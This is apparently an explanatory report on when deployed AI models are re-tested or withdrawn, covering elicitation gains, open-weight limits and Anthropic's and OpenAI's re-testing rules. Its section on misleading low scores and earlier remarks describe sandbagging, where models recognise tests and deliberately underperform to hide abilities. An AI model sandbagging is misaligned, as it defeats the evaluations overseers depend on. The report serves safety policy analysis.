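# Deciding when a deployed AI model must be re-evaluated or withdrawn

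## What it means to re-evaluate or withdraw a deployed model

Re-evaluating a deployed AI model means testing it again after release to see whether the original decision to deploy it still holds. Withdrawing a model means ending access to it because its developer, or an authority over the developer, no longer accepts its risks. Before release, a developer usually tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. It then weighs the results against the protections it has in place and decides whether to release the model. Those results come from a few weeks of testing, but the model may stay in use for a year or more, and people may use it in ways no tester tried.

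Writers on AI safety at first focused mostly on the release decision. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, found very little public work on what a company should do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. Drug regulators and public health insurers have faced a similar problem for much longer, since they too approve products on early evidence.

### What a company deploys

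A model's core is its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Hardly anyone uses weights on their own. A company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters that block dangerous requests or answers, tools such as a web browser, and a computing budget that limits how long the model can work on a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system built around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

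The risk a model poses depends on the whole system it is part of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what frontier models can do varies with context, prompting, tools and the other systems they connect to. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models, while other rules cover systems. But its signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs.

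A company can deploy a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, the connection that other software uses), in which case it can change or stop any part of the system within minutes. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Whoever downloads the weights then chooses the prompt, filters and tools, and can leave the filters out.

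### How a release decision goes stale

Four kinds of change can undo the reasoning behind a release:

- The operator changes the system. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and home-made agent programs that used to stall become good enough to run a campaign against a small country's government.
- Elicitation improves. Elicitation means the methods used to draw out a model's full ability: prompting, tools, extra computing time, further training. A team that gives a year-old model better tools may watch it finish a hacking task that it failed before release.
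- Use shifts. Google meant its Gemma models for software developers, and in 2025 it learned that members of the public were asking one of them factual questions.
- Knowledge of the threat changes. A company learns that criminals have used a rival's similar model in a kind of attack that its own experts had thought impractical.

These categories can overlap. Extra computing time is a system change when the operator grants it to every customer, and elicitation when a tester buys it for an experiment. An operator knows about its own changes beforehand, even when it tells nobody else (a silent update), so it can test first. News about elicitation, use or threats arrives irregularly, mostly from outside, and can concern a model that nobody has changed for months. Companies that sign the Code commit to finishing a new assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market. For everything else,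 they have "a reasonable amount of time" after they become aware of it.

New evidence about the tests can weaken an old safety result even if the model, its users and its attackers have not changed. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

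A company can wait for such news and improvise, or it can set triggers in advance. A trigger is a condition, such as a date, a measured change or an incident, that obliges someone to re-evaluate the model. The Code requires something similar. When a developer reports why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and it must revise the report if one of them occurs.

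### The range of responses

A poor re-evaluation result does not have to lead to withdrawal. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe, with the tools that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for each. They called these tools "deployment corrections". European law gives "withdrawal" and "recall" narrower meanings than the general ones below.

| Response | What the operator does | Tools in O'Brien and colleagues |
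|---|---|---|
| Correct the documents | Revises its account of the model's abilities, risks and proper uses | None |
| Add safeguards | Adds filters, monitoring or safety training, and leaves access as it was | Output filters; further training to remove a dangerous ability |
| Restrict | Keeps the model available with fewer users, uses, tools or permissions | Blocklists and allowlists; caps on requests; limits on tools, autonomy and customer fine-tuning; bans on high-stakes uses |
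| Suspend | Ends access for a time, pending a repair or an inquiry | Temporary removal from the market; a moratorium until independent reviewers approve a return |
| Withdraw | Ends access because it no longer accepts the risks | Full removal from the market; destruction of the model and its data |
| Recall | Gets back, or disables, copies that others hold | None |

A company can combine these tools. For example, it might let outside auditors keep full access to the model, including the right to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), while removing that right for everyone else. The tools are graded because a company whose only option is to switch everything off will hesitate to use it.

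They also described a four-stage process, modelled on a guide to computer-security incidents from the US standards agency NIST. First, a company prepares by working out what could go wrong and writing down who may decide what. Second, it monitors the model and sorts real alarms from false ones. Third, it carries out the correction and warns customers and the authorities. Fourth, it repairs the model, restores service if it can, and reviews what happened. In one of their examples, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or a harmless agent that takes the same abilities to design. When the company has that evidence, it calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to an allowlist of safety-critical customers, and moves everybody else back to the previous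 generation of the model until it has fixed the problem.

The paper is less specific about who may act, and lets each company decide how to divide that authority. It offers examples from elsewhere, among them Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line. Some harms happen too quickly for a human to prevent. A filter has to block the text of a pathogen design before the user sees it, so the company must automate that step and keep human judgment for cases it did not foresee when it set its thresholds.

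All of this was a proposal. The scenarios are fictional, and the argument for the process relies on an analogy with cybersecurity, where defenders usually have a clearer idea of what an intrusion looks like.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

The scheme also assumes that the company still controls the weights. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models for that reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. A downloaded model is a file that anyone can copy perfectly and that runs without contacting its developer, and no register shows who has it. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but existing copies will still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both treat the release of weights as irreversible.

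Google's handling of Gemma shows how limited a withdrawal can be. In autumn 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, invented an accusation and supplied links to news stories that did not exist. According to VentureBeat, Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*, in TechRadar, reported Google's explanation that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which Google said it "never intended". The headlines might have led readers to think Gemma was gone, but Google had only restricted it, and developers could still use it through the API.

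The weights stayed available too. Blackburn made this her main complaint in a second letter to Google, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that Google had acknowledged developers still had full access, and that those developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure presumably counts downloads, not people. Blackburn was a party to the dispute, but she was right that developers could still use copies of the model. Google's own page for a compressed Gemma 3, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the commands for running it on a private computer. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could have shut Gemma down only on its own servers.

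Repairs have the same limit as removal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that an improved version helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Safety training offers weak protection in the meantime, because a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and one skilled team can then republish the model without its safeguards for everyone else. If a developer decides after release that an open model's risks are unacceptable, Tse and colleagues see only "ecosystem-level responses" left. These would include watching public sites for modified copies, sharing warnings about misuse, and strengthening society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Taking a very large model off the main download sites might still help, since running one takes substantial hardware and skill. It would help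 least against well-resourced attackers, who are the main worry with models of that size.

So developers of open-weight models have to make nearly all their judgments before release. Tse and colleagues want them to test what a hostile expert could get out of the weights by retraining them, and to set a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. They also favour release in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, whose developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, first let vetted security partners examine it, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and has an interest in showing that careful open release is possible, but staging does make sense because the company can still change its mind until it publishes the weights.

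A company can also lose control of a hosted model if thieves copy the weights, which leaves it in the same position as a company that published them.

### Withdrawal and retirement

Companies often retire models, which means ending access for cost or product reasons rather than because of danger, usually when a newer model has replaced the old one. Google seems to have retired Gemma 3 from its servers. Its *Ejecuta Gemma con la API de Gemini*, the Spanish edition of its guide to the hosted service, lists only Gemma 4 models. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that requests to Gemma 3 had begun to fail while Gemma 4 worked normally. One user wanted the older models kept because they often did their tasks perfectly.

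Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because its output included fabricated information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that companies will withdraw a model that behaves badly.

A customer may not be able to tell a withdrawal from a retirement, since the software returns an error either way. But the reason affects what should happen next, because a withdrawal is a warning about every other copy of the model, and perhaps about its close relatives, while a retirement is not. A company worried about a model has some incentive to retire it early without mentioning the risk, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Open weights help users here, because people who miss Gemma 3 can download it and run it themselves.

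### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

A trigger can miss a real danger, or it can cause an unwarranted review or withdrawal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma," in which early action may be useless or harmful and waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

Missing a danger allows harm that, in the worst cases, nobody can reverse. Misses are also hard to learn from, because they usually go unnoticed until something happens. A needless review does less damage. It takes computing power and some weeks of skilled people's time, and perhaps delays a product. But an oversensitive trigger causes so many needless reviews that it ends up producing misses too. O'Brien and colleagues borrow the term "alert fatigue" for this from cybersecurity, where analysts who face a stream of false alarms stop looking hard at any of them.

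A needless withdrawal does far more harm than a needless review. It breaks the applications that customers have built, and in some industries an interruption could cost lives. It also sends business to competitors, who may be less careful. As an invented example, suppose a review causes a loss of 1 unit, a needless withdrawal 50 and a missed danger 1,000, and that a review would find any real danger. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds one in 1,000, while immediate withdrawal makes sense only above about one in twenty (50 divided by 1,050). No company knows its own figures this well, but as long as a review does much less harm than a needless withdrawal, a company should require much weaker evidence to start a review than to withdraw the model.

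Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive the longer a model has been deployed. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to act once a model was built into many other products. They advised developers to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on fallbacks, such as an older model, simpler software or human operators, and to include in the contract a right to impose corrections.

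## Testing an unchanged model again with better methods

A model's test scores can rise after release even if nobody changes its weights, because testers find better instructions and software for it and give it more computing time. Anyone who uses the model, including people who want to misuse it, can make the same improvements.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on such techniques and estimated how much each improved performance. They converted every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because five points on a maths test and five points on a coding test are hard to compare. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without a technique and p* with it. They estimated the model's effective compute, C′, which is the compute that a model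 of the same family would need to score p* without the technique. They called the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique has a gain of 5, the model performs as if it had been trained with five times as much compute.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. One of them was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of facts and arithmetic. Teaching it the tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. Later experiments give more direct evidence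 because they hold one model constant and vary what surrounds it.

### Prompting

The least expensive way to improve a test is to change the instructions given to the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Developers have since trained their models to reason this way unprompted, so testers can no longer gain much by asking for it.

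A model can also improve its own instructions. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. After each failed attempt, the model revised the task description based on what had gone wrong and tried again. It solved more tasks this way than with the same number of plain repeats. The best methods in the study used less than $36 of computing and raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, with no help from an expert or a stronger model.

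The baseline was a single attempt, though, and the improved figure assumes that an attacker can keep retrying from the same starting point. That is realistic for someone studying a file on their own computer, but much less so for someone attacking a live system that locks accounts after a few failures.

### Agent software and tools

Agent software, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, controls what a model sees, which tools it can use, what it remembers and when it stops. Bad agent software can hide most of what a model can do, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official software. OpenAI's staff found that this software discarded the model's private reasoning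 after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. When they kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old moves, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later saw the same effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra, at the same reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with software that preserved its reasoning. The higher score also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

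Outsiders can find such gains quickly. In December 2025, weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, ARC Prize (2025) verified that software from another developer, Poetiq, had raised the model's score on an earlier puzzle set from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so much of the improvement probably came from extra computing time.

For ordinary coding work the evidence is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most such comparisons run each harness only once, although repeating a run can change the score by several points. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many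 of the runs with nothing changed. No harness was best across the models. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of their 45 hardest tasks, and repeating a run with the same harness altered about the same share.

They did find some real effects, but the direction depended on the model. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals with one model, but 14 points above one of those rivals with another.

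These results seem compatible with the ARC ones, because the standard ARC software had a removable handicap, while all three of Liu and Han's harnesses were mature products. If this explanation is right, re-testing should help most when the original testers used crude software, and less when a developer has already tested with good software.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its total score, and recommends testing each model with several scaffolds. This matters for dangerous abilities, where a single newly solved task may be important even if the total doesn't rise. But Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solved in a first run were different from the tasks only it solved in the next, so a new success needs repeating before anyone draws firm conclusions from it. A careful re-test would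 run the old set-up again alongside the new one, to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

### More computing time

Testers usually cap how long a model may work, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the cap is the best-studied way to improve a model's results without changing its weights. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They also included AISI's hacking results, which brought the totals to up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, every model used the same software and made five attempts at each task under each condition. The researchers recorded how many tokens an attempt had used when it first produced a correct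 answer, so one long run also gave the score at every smaller budget.

The table gives the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured on the five main benchmarks when they raised the budget from the upper end of what published tests allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
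| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already use large budgets on them. Scores on the medical benchmark barely rose with a budget hundreds of times larger.

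In half the attempts, the software also told the model whether each answer was right, which is feedback that real users often lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget raised the score by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers are more likely than most users to get such feedback, because they can see whether they have broken into a system.

AISI has also found some of its clearest gains in hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The post describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could take it over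 a capability threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons. A model's horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

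These tests are not very expensive. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500. That is much less than a needless withdrawal would cost, though staff time and harder tasks would raise the figure.

Older models seem to benefit less from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors did. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise describes diminishing returns, and argues that training compute still limits what a model can do however long it runs. So a developer re-testing a two-year-old model should probably expect less improvement over the earlier results than with a new model.

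### Light further training

A re-test of an old model should include a small amount of extra training, even though this changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, makes a new model. Anyone who has the weights, or whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model, can do the same cheaply.

Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 records of its own successes at the practice exercises, and it then did better on exercises it had not trained on. Thirty-three examples are presumably too few to teach much about hacking, so the training mostly made the model use skills it already had more reliably. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times. The study tested one fairly small model on one kind of task, so it provides little evidence of how much the same method would improve a frontier model.

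Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that the costs are low more generally, since fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the original training compute. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, and a developer's staff are unlikely to think of everything those people will try.

### How OpenAI reclassified Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed its official judgment of Astra after further tests. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level.

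On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and kept testing the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra did meet the threshold.

According to the later post, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The test could not measure any further improvement, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, all made public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. Astra also discovered two previously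 unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser, and on a hardened operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group at first. It then released the model, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements.

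OpenAI attributes the reclassification to more evidence and additional evaluations. But it was still developing Astra during those weeks, so the weights may have changed between the two announcements. Astra is therefore weaker evidence about fixed weights than the experiments above. It is better evidence about procedure, because OpenAI tightened its controls when it had only a doubt. That decision was easier than it would have been for a released model, since no customer depended on Astra yet.

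### Why a low score may mislead

Testers sometimes keep scores down on purpose. When AISI estimates time horizons, it uses a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but the results understate what someone could do with a larger token budget.

A model that knows about weapons may also fail a test of that knowledge because safety training has taught it to refuse dangerous requests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Developers can find refusals fairly easily by reading the transcripts.

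Sandbagging is a harder problem, because a model that detects signs of a test might perform worse than it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden abilities among the reasons that AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did.

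Most of the methods in this section do little about a model that is holding back. More tokens and better tools help a model that is trying, but a model can hold back at any budget. Light training on successful answers might draw out a hidden ability, but only if the model sometimes succeeds or the testers can supply the answers themselves. The two possible results of a re-test therefore deserve different weight, because success at a dangerous task under sound conditions shows that the model has the ability, while failure shows only that this set-up did not draw it out.

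Scores can be too high as well. When Liu and Han first gave coding agents access to the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access. A re-test that adds web access without checking for this could lead to a review, or even a withdrawal, over a skill the model doesn't have.

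### Working out an expiry date

If elicitation keeps improving, a safety result has something like a shelf life. Let h be the model's headroom, expressed as the factor by which its effective compute would have to grow to reach the capability threshold. Let g be the factor by which better elicitation multiplies effective compute each month. After t months the total gain is g multiplied by itself t times, or gᵗ. The model reaches the threshold when gᵗ = h, which gives

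T = ln(h) / ln(g)

where T is the number of months until the old result expires.

If h is 4, for example, the model would reach the threshold when its effective compute quadrupled. If elicitation gains double every six months, g is about 1.12 and T is 12 months. If they double every three months, g is about 1.26 and T is 6 months. The developer must also subtract the time a re-test takes from T. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification of Astra. If a re-test takes a month, it has to begin by month 11 in the slower case and month 5 in the faster one. Anthropic's rules have used six months of elicitation progress as the trigger, which would be early enough in the slower case but a month late in the faster one.

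These numbers are illustrative. No agreed measure of g exists, and producing one would be hard. Most of the experiments above compare methods at about the same date, which shows how much room for improvement a model has. But g is a speed, so measuring it would mean testing the same weights with the best available methods every few months for years. Converting the results to effective compute would also require an estimate of how a model with more training compute would score unaided, and for the most capable model in existence, there may be no such model.

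Headroom is no easier to measure, because companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, as OpenAI does with "Critical", and nobody has a reliable way to convert such a definition into a multiple of compute. If the release tests underestimated the model and h was really 2, T falls to six months in the slower case and three months in the faster one.

The formula also assumes that progress is smooth. If returns diminished, g would shrink as a model aged, and the calculated date would come too early. Sudden jumps are the bigger danger. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a factor of 5 on the tasks they suited, so any one of these could use up a headroom of 4 as soon as somebody applied it to a dangerous task that it suited. This is a good reason to pair a fixed date with a second trigger, such as the publication of a technique that produces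 a large gain on a similar model. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protections at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous.

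## Anthropic's rules for re-testing its models, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had public rules since September 2023 about when it must re-test them. The rules are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set out levels of AI ability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. To apply the policy, Anthropic had to know which level a model had reached, so it needed a rule about how long a test result stayed valid.

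| Version | Effective | What sets off a new look | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Three months pass | Evaluate again |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of better elicitation accumulate | Carry out a comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Three to six months pass, or a much more capable model appears | Publish a Risk Report on all public models, or discuss the new model separately |
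| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.0, but a new model must exceed every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | As in 3.0, with information up to 30 days old |

### From three months to six

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, on a page it still updates (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, but argued that the delay had improved them because staff had used the time to work on elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy, released with the review, extended the interval to six months because the shorter deadline had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

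Three days hardly matter, but the reason for the change is good, since a crude test gives a misleading result however often a company repeats it. Unfortunately, version 2.0 also dropped a second protection. The old policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic found that its methods could not establish such a buffer with confidence, and replaced it with informal forecasts.

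Each of the two changes makes the other riskier. In the expiry formula from the previous section, a headroom of 6 lasts about 15 months if elicitation gains double every six months, and nearly 8 months if they double every three. Testing every six months, plus a month to run the tests, would fit within both periods. But without a known buffer, nobody can tell whether six months is short enough.

### The trigger in version 2.2

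Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a quick first check of "new and existing models, as needed", to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute on risky tasks was at least four times higher, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent software had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because, it wrote, "we do not yet have a metric" for their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

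That assessment had four parts. Anthropic had to map the likely ways the model could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out, and forecast how results might improve before the next round. For the third part, testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompts. They were supposed to finish within about a month.

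The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that it was, the company had to treat the model as having crossed one and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it could block certain answers, make its monitoring more sensitive, or substitute a less capable model in a particular subject. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic committed to "de-deploy the model" and offer a weaker one until the full safeguards were ready, a step it expected to need rarely.

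The calendar clause was crude because the six-month interval stayed the same however fast progress was. But it meant that a model could come due for testing simply because time had passed, which is necessary when the model stays the same but its tools improve. The main loophole was the phrase "as needed", which let Anthropic decide when to make the quick check on an existing model.

### Risk Reports

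Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. For each model, the report must give evidence about dangerous abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose notable changes in safeguards since the previous report.

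The policy requires a report to include test results, but it does not require new tests of a model that an earlier report covered. It no longer sets a minimum standard of elicitation like the one in version 2.2, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group. The policy also no longer includes the commitment to de-deploy a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make deployment decisions in light of the report, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause.

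Version 3.0 also introduced separate analyses of individual models between reports, and version 3.3 refined the rules for them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company must publish such an analysis in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public.
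- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed. It then has 30 days.

Version 3.4 added a "coverage date", which lets a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic immediately used the full 30 days in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August, which covered its models as of 15 July.

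Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appears to give older models little attention. Its contents list shows more than 60 pages on misalignment, of which about one covers all models other than the two strongest, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Such brief coverage may be reasonable for misalignment, where the strongest models probably pose most of the risk. It would be harder to justify for misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

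### Would better tools for an old model set anything off?

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in August. In September, a programmer outside the company releases agent software that makes an old Claude model, still on sale, far better at planning how to produce a known chemical weapon.

Neither rule in version 3.4 would require an analysis before the next report. The first applies when Anthropic deploys a model, which it has not done here. Even if it had, the old model is probably still weaker than the newest one. The second covers only internal models and leaves out chemical weapons. The new software could improve every Claude model at once, including the strongest, without triggering either rule, because both depend on how a new or newly risky model compares with those already analysed.

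Anthropic might still notice, because it pays outsiders who find ways around its filters and collects intelligence about threats. It could also re-test early, but the policy wouldn't require it to. A US law that Anthropic has proposed would leave a similar gap. Developers would have to publish a system card, which summarizes a model's tests and safeguards, but they would have to update it only if they substantially modified the model, which nobody has done in this example.

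It is reasonable for the rule to concentrate on the strongest model, because if that model is safe enough with the new software, a weaker one with the same software and safeguards should be safe too. But this reasoning holds only if the old model's safeguards are just as good and somebody has tested the strongest model with the new software.

Version 2.2 would not have reacted quickly either. If the software had appeared just after a comprehensive assessment, the next one might not have been due for six months, and testing would have taken about another month. The longest wait under version 3.4 is also about seven months, because a development just after one report's coverage date may have to wait for the next report, which can be published up to six months after the current one. Either wait would exceed the six months in the previous section's faster case. If Anthropic publishes every three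 months, the longest wait under version 3.4 falls to about four months. Version 3.4 can therefore be faster, but it requires an analysis, whereas version 2.2 required new tests with realistic tools. Neither version has a trigger for the release of a technique that makes existing models much more dangerous.

### The argument over flexible reports

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was that it alone could not control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, it argued, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't explain why the company should test its own models less predictably, since re-testing is far less of a burden than pausing.

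The better argument for Risk Reports is that they cover more than a test of one model, which shows little about whether filters work, who has access, or how staff use the model inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment than checks on a single model at its public release. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and carries out such assessments itself, so it has some stake in the approach.

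Regular reports can also reveal failures of safeguards. According to a blog post on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It revised its earlier judgment about known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A trigger based on effective compute could not have detected the gap, because the model's abilities had not changed. But eleven months is longer than the longest interval between reports, so regular reporting doesn't guarantee that a company will find such a gap promptly.

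Critics object mostly to the loss of firm promises. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, anticipated this complaint and argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

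A revisable rule can still be useful while it is in force. An outsider could ask whether Anthropic had tested a model within six months, and the company's admission about the three days shows that it could answer precisely. By contrast, "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

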